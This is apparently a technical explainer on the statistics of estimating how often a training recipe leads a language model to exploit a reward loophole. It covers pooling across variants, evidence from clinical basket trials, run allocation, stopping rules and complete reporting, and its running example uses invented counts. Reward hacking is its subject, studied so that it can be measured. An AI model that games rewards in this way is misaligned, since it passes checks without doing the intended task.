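| 90% | 1.7% | 5.2% |

The laboratory could claim a 95% probability that the target's rate is below 10% only if it had given the borrowing prior a weight of at least 38% before seeing the target's runs. Readers can then judge whether they would have accepted that weight, without having to agree on a single value.

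### Power priors and robust meta-analytic priors

A *power prior* discounts the other variants' data by raising their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1. For exploit counts this simply multiplies the runs. One exploit in fifty runs with a = 0.2 counts as 0.2 exploits in ten runs. If no other prior contributes, the posterior mean is

(y + a·y₀) / (n + a·n₀)

where y₀ and n₀ are the exploits and runs of the other variants. This has the same form as partial pooling, with M = a·n₀ and μ = y₀/n₀. A power of 0.127 turns the fifty runs into 6.36, so a power prior with a fixed power has the same bias formula as before. After three exploits in ten runs it gives 19%, because the conflict between the target and the other variants does not reduce the borrowing.

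Other versions choose the power from the data. *A Bayesian Basket Trial Design Using Local Power Prior* (2023) develops a three-component version for trials that pool patient subgroups and finds that it performs about as well as EXNEX in statistical power and false positives. These comparisons can slightly overstate the benefit of borrowing. Separate analyses of small groups often have a false-positive rate below the nominal one because counts are whole numbers. Here the rate was about 6.4%, while the researchers tuned the borrowing methods to 10%, so some of the extra statistical power may come from the more lenient threshold.

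A *meta-analytic prior* treats the target as a new member of the family and uses the predicted distribution of its rate. Unlike Beta(1, 49), it allows for differences among the other variants, so their fifty runs count for less than fifty runs of the target. The ceiling M still applies. The *robust* version adds a weak component, as the mixture above does.

Suppose we know that the family has a mean of 2% and M = 6.36. With equal prior weights on this beta distribution and Beta(1, 1), three exploits in ten runs give a weight on borrowing of 11% and an estimate of 32%, while no exploits in ten runs give 91% and 1.5%. Allowing for heterogeneity makes the prior more compatible with a high count, but after ten runs without an exploit the estimate is even lower than with Beta(1, 49). As in the earlier comparison of values of M, the estimate is lower because a family with widely varying rates contains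 many recipes with rates near zero.

### Evidence from trials that pool patient subgroups

Cancer researchers have tested these methods extensively for *basket trials*, which give one drug to small groups of patients who have different cancers, usually with a shared mutation. The patients in a group correspond to the runs of a variant, and a response to the drug corresponds to an exploit. Researchers simulate many trials with known response rates and count how often each method reaches the wrong decision.

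A high rate is good news in basket trials but bad news for exploits, so their error rates need careful translation. A false positive in a basket trial means that responsive subgroups make a treatment look effective in a subgroup where it isn't, much as risky variants can make a safe recipe look dangerous. Laboratories are more afraid of overlooking a risky recipe because the other variants are safe, which corresponds to missing the one responsive subgroup among several unresponsive ones. Both error rates are therefore relevant, although papers on basket trials mostly emphasise false positives.

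Thall, Wathen and colleagues (2003), in *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, designed a trial of the drug imatinib in ten types of sarcoma. They modelled the log odds of response as normally distributed across types. The trial would stop recruiting patients with a given type if at least eight had been evaluated and the probability that the type's response rate exceeded 30% fell below 0.5%.

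Results in one type could change the decision for another. There were ten types with eight patients each. When five types had no responses and the other five had one each, the five with no responses stopped. When three types had no responses, two had one each and five had two each, the three with no responses continued, although their own data were the same as those of the types that stopped in the first case.

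In the simulations, borrowing helped when all ten types had an unpromising rate of 10%. The five types that recruited quickly stopped early 77% of the time, up from 67% without borrowing. When one of these five had a true rate of 30% and the other nine types had 10%, the trial wrongly stopped the responsive type in about 9.5% of simulations. That share fell to 4.3% when all five quickly recruiting types were responsive. The paper does not report how often separate analyses would have stopped the lone responsive type, so we can't tell how much of the 9.5% is due to borrowing.

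These effects are modest because the model borrows very little information across types. Its prior allows for very large differences between types and gives a probability of only about 1 in 70,000 to a standard deviation of the log odds below 1.2, the approximate value in the running example. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses*, from the manual for the software package trialr, fits the model to an early stage of such a trial. A type with three responses in seven patients (43%) gets an estimate of 44%, although the overall response rate is 57%. For a type with no patients, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%.

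A prior that favours small differences gives very different results. Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, simulated four subgroups with up to 30 patients each. They set every method's threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate in each subgroup if all four had a response rate of 20%. The standard hierarchical model used a prior meant to be uninformative about the spread of response rates across subgroups. The calibrated model instead calculated the spread from a chi-squared statistic that measures how unequal the observed rates are.

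| True response rates | Decision counted | Separate | Hierarchical | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four | treatment effective, in each subgroup | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| 35% in one, 20% in three | treatment effective, in the first | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| 35% in one, 15% in three | treatment effective, in the first | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| 20% in one, 45% in three | treatment effective, in the first (wrong) | 10% | 55% | 12% |

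The first row shows why researchers want to borrow information across groups. The next two rows are closest to the laboratory's problem, because a method that declares the treatment ineffective in them has missed the group with the high rate. When the other groups had a rate of 15%, the standard model missed that group 59% of the time, compared with 28% for separate analyses. With a half-normal prior on the spread, the model still missed it 47% of the time.

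Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, had already reported that the hierarchical approach did not work well in their simulations. Such small trials seemed to contain too little information to determine whether borrowing was appropriate. Chu and Yuan attribute this to the small number of groups, which also limits how well M can be estimated from the six variants. Even with a perfect estimate of M, the estimate for a group that differs from the rest would still have a bias of M/(M + n) · (μ − p). Estimating the spread more accurately improves decisions across the family but does not guarantee a low error rate for its most unusual member.

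Chu and Yuan's calibration controls the errors much better, but it needs the expected low and high rates in advance and works only when the counts show a difference. When three subgroups had a rate of 30% and the fourth 20%, the fourth's false positive rate rose to 20%. The signal can be even weaker for exploit counts. When the target's rate is 20%, the typical counts are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which give a chi-squared statistic of 7.4. The statistic would average about 5 if all six rates were equal, so 7.4 is only weak evidence that one recipe is ten times as risky as the others.

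*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) is more recent and includes EXNEX. It simulated five subgroups of 13 patients each, with a response rate of 15% where the drug was ineffective and 45% where it worked. All methods were calibrated to 10% false positives when the drug worked in no subgroup. When it worked in one, false positives in the others rose to 16.9% with the standard hierarchical model and 11.8% with EXNEX. When it worked in two to four, the hierarchical model's rate was between 21.6% and 42.1%, while EXNEX's reached 16.1% with four.

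EXNEX therefore limits the damage but gives up most of the benefit of pooling. When the drug worked in all five subgroups, separate analyses detected this 88.0% of the time and EXNEX 92.2%. The standard hierarchical model, the calibrated one and a method that averages over different groupings all detected a lone subgroup with a rate of 35% less often than separate analyses did.

Daniells and colleagues also think EXNEX responds too weakly to differences in the data, because researchers usually fix the prior probability of borrowing at 50%. Their modification sets this probability according to how similar the groups' results are. In its strictest form, a group borrows only if its observed rate exactly matches at least one other group's. This kept false positives to 11.2% or less in the main scenarios with one to four effective subgroups.

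The strict rule would not protect a laboratory with many clean variants. It would correctly keep a target with three exploits in ten runs separate from them. But a risky target with no exploits in ten runs would match every other clean variant exactly, so the rule would let it borrow from them. Counts of zero are normal when exploits are rare, so matching zeros are little evidence that variants are similar.

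How well the model can separate an unusual group from the others also depends on the size of the difference. Wojciekowski (2026), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, reran EXNEX simulations with three groups that had a response rate of 10% and a fourth, with ten patients, that had a rate of 50%. The fourth group's estimate averaged 46.7%, a bias of −3.3 points. Its root mean squared error was about 15.2 points, compared with 15.8 when the group was estimated separately. But a 50% rate produces no responses in ten patients only about once in a thousand trials, while a 20% rate does so more than a hundred times as often.

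Wojciekowski also applied EXNEX to the real sarcoma trial, in which 28 of 179 patients responded. One sarcoma type with no responses in 13 patients got an estimate of 5.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 19.4%. Another type, with no responses in only two patients, got 13.0%, which is close to the overall rate of 15.6% because the estimate depends almost entirely on data from the other nine types.

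Borrowing can reduce false positives when the groups really are alike. In *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019), three borrowing methods produced fewer false positives than separate analyses when the treatment worked in no subgroup. But it is hard to know in advance that the groups are alike. Freidlin and Korn consider simple pooling useful when there is a strong reason to expect uniform results, whereas *Design and analysis of umbrella trials* recommends using complete pooling only rarely. Pooling rarely is safer for training recipes, since even a change of learning rate may alter the exploit probability. The umbrella trials paper also suggests using expert opinion to set the weights when there are too few groups to estimate how much they vary. A laboratory would therefore choose M or the mixture weight before seeing the target's count, and show the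 result for other choices.

### Leaving out one variant at a time

Refitting the model with one variant left out at a time shows which variants the estimate depends on. The next table gives the results for the running example, using the moment method for each refit.

| Variant left out | Family mean | M | Estimate for A | 95% upper bound for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 6.4 | 3.9% | 13.4% |
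| B or E (0 of 10) | 12% | 7.6 | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| C or F (1 of 10) | 10% | 4.4 | 3.1% | 12.1% |
| D (4 of 10) | 4% | infinite | 4.0% | 12.1% |

The estimate for A changes most when the laboratory removes a clean variant, because each clean variant makes the family look safer. Removing D causes a switch to complete pooling, but the estimate barely changes because two large changes happen to cancel. The laboratory should therefore compare the family mean and M as well as the estimate.

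A second check leaves out each variant in turn and predicts its count from the others. Without D, the fitted model gives all variants the same 4% rate. At that rate, the probability of four or more exploiting runs in ten is 0.04%, which is strong evidence against equal rates. If rates vary between variants, with the same mean and M = 6.36, the probability is 2.0%. D is also the most extreme of six variants, and the chance that at least one of six would look this unusual could be as high as 12%. So D does not clearly fall outside a family with varying rates, although the value of 6.36 came from a fit that included D.

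D also shows what could go wrong with A. If the laboratory had predicted D's rate from the other five variants before training D, the model would have given an estimate of 4% with an upper bound of 12.1%. D actually exploited in 40% of its runs, so borrowing would have failed seriously for one of the laboratory's own six variants.

The same check cannot show that A is riskier than its relatives. When the model is fitted to the other five variants, it gives ten clean runs of A a probability of 43%, so A's count looks normal. Because zero is the lowest possible count, it could look surprising only in a family with high exploit rates, where it would suggest that A is unusually safe. For a target with no observed exploits, leave-one-out checks can reveal a fragile family mean or an unreliable M, but only more runs of the target can show that its own rate is high.

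## How should runs be divided among variants, and what should be reported?

A laboratory should spread its runs over many variants to estimate the family mean, but use most of them on a single recipe to estimate that recipe's exploit probability. With sixty runs, the best plan for either aim is the worst for the other. Under any plan, the laboratory should report every variant it trained, because leaving out two in which no exploits were seen can double the estimate for the target recipe.

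### Sixty runs under two aims

Because runs of one variant share its rate, n of them count for the family mean as only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The denominator is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With ρ = 11/81, the laboratory's six variants with ten runs each are worth 27 independent runs, as before. Thirty variants with two runs each are worth 53, and the standard error of a 10% family mean falls from 5.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

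For the target recipe A, the other variants' runs are together worth at most 6.4 runs of A. The table compares six ways to divide the budget. Its last column gives the standard error of a moment estimate of ρ, assuming the family mean is known.

| Division of sixty runs | Worth for the family mean | Worth for A | Standard error of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of A | 6.7 | 60 | no estimate |
| 30 of A, 5 of each of six others | 25.5 | 34.6 | 0.22 |
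| 10 of each of six variants, including A | 27 | 14.8 | 0.20 |
| 5 of each of twelve, including A | 38.9 | 10.3 | 0.19 |
| 2 of each of thirty, including A | 52.8 | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| 1 of each of sixty, including A | 60 | 6.7 | no estimate |

If only A matters and all runs require the same resources, every run should go to A. The first run of another variant is worth only M/(M + 2), or 0.76, of a run of A, and later ones are worth less. Using only A would also give an upper bound that doesn't depend on assumptions about a family.

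Runs of other variants make sense if they already exist or take much less compute. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a run of the small model took about a quarter of the compute of a run of the larger one. At that ratio, roughly the first six small-model runs, each from a different variant, would be worth the compute if model size gave no reason to expect a different exploit rate. That assumption is doubtful.

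Concentrating the other runs on a single variant is a poor choice. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, which covers borrowing from earlier clinical trials, gives the variance of a prediction from one earlier trial as 2τ² + σ². Here τ² is the variance of true effects between trials and σ² is the earlier trial's sampling variance. Making the earlier trial larger reduces only σ². Similarly, one other variant provides at most as much information about A as M/2, or 3.2, runs of A would, however many times the laboratory trains that variant.

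### A compromise that still estimates the spread

One run per variant gives the most precise family mean but no information about ρ, and two runs per variant give very little. Among the equal divisions in the table, the best compromise is five runs of each of twelve variants, which estimates both the family mean and ρ more precisely than ten runs of each of six. But none of these plans estimates ρ well, since every standard error for ρ is larger than its true value of 0.136.

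A laboratory that mainly cares about A but also wants to learn about the family could use the allocation in the second row. It gives more than twice as much information about A as six equal groups of ten, and only a little less about the family mean and ρ.

Very precise estimates of the family mean require a minimum number of variants, no matter how many runs each variant gets. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* derives such a minimum for trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. In the running example, the variance of the rates is 0.0122, so a standard error of three percentage points requires at least 0.0122/0.03² ≈ 13.6, which rounds up to 14 variants.

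New variants may also need preparation, such as rebuilding an old environment, and the cost of this can outweigh the savings from a smaller sample. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* gives an example in a planning table for quality checks. In one scenario with an intraclass correlation of 0.01, two clusters of 13 samples cost $1,260, while 20 clusters of one sample cost $10,200 despite needing six fewer samples in total.

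If preparing a variant costs as much as c runs, the family mean is most precise for a given budget when each variant gets about

n = √(M · c)

runs. With M = 6.36 and c = 4, that is five runs per variant. When ρ is unknown, *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* recommends planning for its largest plausible value. If the laboratory thinks ρ could be as high as 0.30, M falls to 2.33 and the best number of runs per variant falls to three.

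### The same error in agent benchmarks

People who test AI agents face the same problem when they run each task several times. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, drawing each task's success probability at random between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Grouping attempts by task gave a standard error of 7.3 percentage points, while treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points, about a third as much.

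The variance inflation explains the gap. Probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have ρ = 1/3, so 20 attempts per task inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + 19/3, or 7.3, and the standard error by a factor of 2.7. The ratio in the simulated data was 2.9.

Milletarì and Kundu also distinguish between the average over these 20 tasks and the average over the population the tasks came from. The standard error of the first was only 0.020, and more attempts at the same tasks could make it as small as desired, but they would not remove the uncertainty about other tasks. A laboratory should likewise say whether its average describes the six variants it trained or the family of variants it might train.

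*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rankings of language models. It analyses benchmarks in which models work through *scaffolds*, the software that gives them tools. Its reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. When the limiting factor was the small number of scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. For rankings meant to hold across different kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

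### When to stop training

A laboratory can save runs by checking results as they arrive. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for tests of language models. The tool stops repeating a question once the credible interval for that question's success rate is narrow enough, and it stops a whole group of questions once the interval for their average success rate is narrow enough. A fallback rule can also end testing when an interval has almost stopped shrinking.

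In nine validation settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The final scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. The method assumes that the observations in a group are exchangeable and that the questions come in random order.

When successes are rare, a long series of failures quickly produces a narrow interval. To compensate, the tool by default multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated rate is below 1%. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the adjustment, but continued to 910 trials with it and gave an estimate of 0.8%.

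This rule would need further changes to suit exploits, even after replacing questions with variants and repeated answers with training runs. A variant would need about 58 clean runs to reach a target width of five percentage points, or about 290 with the fivefold adjustment. The tool's group average covers only the questions tested, so its interval would describe the six trained variants and not the family. The default prior would also need changing, because it is centred on 50% and gives only a 2.5% chance that a typical question's success rate is below 5%.

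The intervals' stated probability also needs checking. In a simulation with moderate differences between questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

For a target recipe, a stopping rule based on the upper bound is more useful than one based on the interval's width. If the laboratory wants to show that A's rate is below 5%, it needs 59 clean runs and can stop as soon as one run exploits, because the plan has then failed. A recipe with a 10% rate would be stopped after ten runs on average, while a safe recipe would usually complete all 59.

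This rule inflates the observed rate, since every series that stops early ends with an exploit. For a recipe with a true rate of 10%, dividing one exploit by the number of runs gives 26% on average. Anyone who pools such variants needs to know how the laboratory decided when to stop.

The laboratory also cannot change the rule partway through. One exploit in 93 runs gives the same 5% upper bound, so the laboratory might be tempted to continue to 93 runs after a single exploit. If it did, a recipe with a rate of exactly 5% would pass 7.5% of the time, either with 59 clean runs or with one exploit in 93.

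*Group-sequential tests* avoid this by fixing the batches and the maximum number of runs in advance and using thresholds that account for repeated checks. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, counting each whole training run as one observation. In one example, it adds five runs per algorithm at a time, up to 30. Five runs are sometimes enough for its test, which compares the scores of different algorithms. They give little information about a rare exploit, since a recipe with a 10% exploit rate produces five clean runs 59% of the time.

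Pilditch points out that a Bayesian posterior with a fixed prior does not depend on the stopping rule, but using such a posterior does not prevent the higher error rate for a recipe at 5%.

Training runs also finish at different times. If exploiting runs tend to crash or end early, an analysis of the finished runs will include too few or too many exploiting runs. The laboratory should therefore wait until a whole batch has ended before analyzing it. It should also train the variants in random order so that a software update does not affect only some variants.

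### Choosing variants after seeing their counts

The laboratory can get very different estimates for A by choosing which of its six variants to include.

| Variants included | Estimate for A |
|---|---|
| all six | 3.9% |
| A and those with exploits (C, D, F) | 7.8% |
| only those without exploits (A, B, E) | 0% |

A researcher could plausibly explain each choice, because D uses a larger model, E uses an old environment, and F uses an unusual number of rollouts. But an explanation written after the counts are known is weak evidence that the choice did not depend on them.

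The results can also influence the choice of statistical method. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* notes that researchers often already have the earlier data when they choose how to borrow from it. A laboratory in that position can at least fix the method and the value of M before seeing A's count.

Unreported variants cause the same bias, but readers cannot see it. *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis* (2026) simulated this with sets of fifty medical studies, each with 25 to 100 people. About 37 studies in each set were published, and larger studies and those with higher true event rates were more likely to be included. The true median rate was 11.9%. A binomial model with normal log odds, fitted only to the published studies, gave about 12.6% when rates varied little between studies and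 14.0% when they varied a lot. The bias almost disappeared when the model was fitted to all fifty.

Selective publication does more harm when studies are heterogeneous, because the missing studies then differ more from the published ones. The paper proposes a correction that assumes a particular relationship between a study's chance of being published and its size and true rate. The correction worked well when that assumption was right, but all the corrections tested failed when publication depended on statistical significance instead.

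In a real data set on infections from catheters, two of the correction methods lowered the estimated infection rate as the assumed number of missing studies increased, and two raised it. The paper's method also needs about ten published studies and does not yet work with the beta-binomial model. For six training variants, a complete list is therefore the only reliable protection.

Complete counts also let readers check the borrowing. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* combines four earlier studies with 983 patients into a mixture of two beta distributions. Because the studies differ so much, the mixture has the same variance as a single beta distribution based on about 32 patients. Its mean is 17.9%, which is higher than the event rate calculated from any of the four studies' counts (2.8% to 16.7%). There may be a good reason for this, but readers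 need the counts to notice the discrepancy.

### A filled-in report for variant A

The following report uses the running example. The settings and the collapsed run are invented, like the counts.

Before training, the laboratory wrote down that it would include every variant that differed from A in one setting and whose environment rewarded a hand-written version of the exploit. It planned to run each variant ten times without early stopping and to count every launched run, including those that collapsed. It trained no other variants. A uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a four-billion-parameter model, environment version 3 and 8 rollouts per prompt.

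| Variant | Changed setting | Exploit count | Collapsed | Reason for inclusion, written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 of 10 | 0 | target recipe |
| B | learning rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 10 | 0 | direction of the effect unknown |
| C | learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 of 10 | 1 | direction of the effect unknown |
| D | eight billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 0 | effect of size unclear in earlier work |
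| E | environment version 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 | hand-written exploit earns the reward |
| F | 32 rollouts per prompt | 1 of 10 | 0 | same loophole; rate may be higher |

The main analysis treats the six rates as draws from one beta distribution and does not adjust for the settings. The moment method gives a family mean of 10%, ρ = 0.136 and M = 6.36. Six variants are too few to estimate M well, so the report also shows results for M = 2 and M = 20, with the family mean kept at 10%. The partial-pooling bounds are somewhat too low because they treat M and the family mean as known.

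| Analysis | Estimate for A | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0% | 25.9% |
| Partial pooling, M = 6.36 | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| Complete pooling | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| Partial pooling, M = 2 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Partial pooling, M = 20 | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Refitted without B, or without E | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Refitted without C, or without F | 3.1% | 12.1% |
| Refitted without D (M becomes infinite) | 4.0% | 12.1% |

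The report's summary reads: "The exploit did not emerge in ten runs of A. These runs alone are compatible with a rate of up to 25.9%. If A is a typical member of this family, we estimate its rate at 3.9%, with an upper bound of 13.4%. We had no evidence about A's own rate beyond its ten runs."
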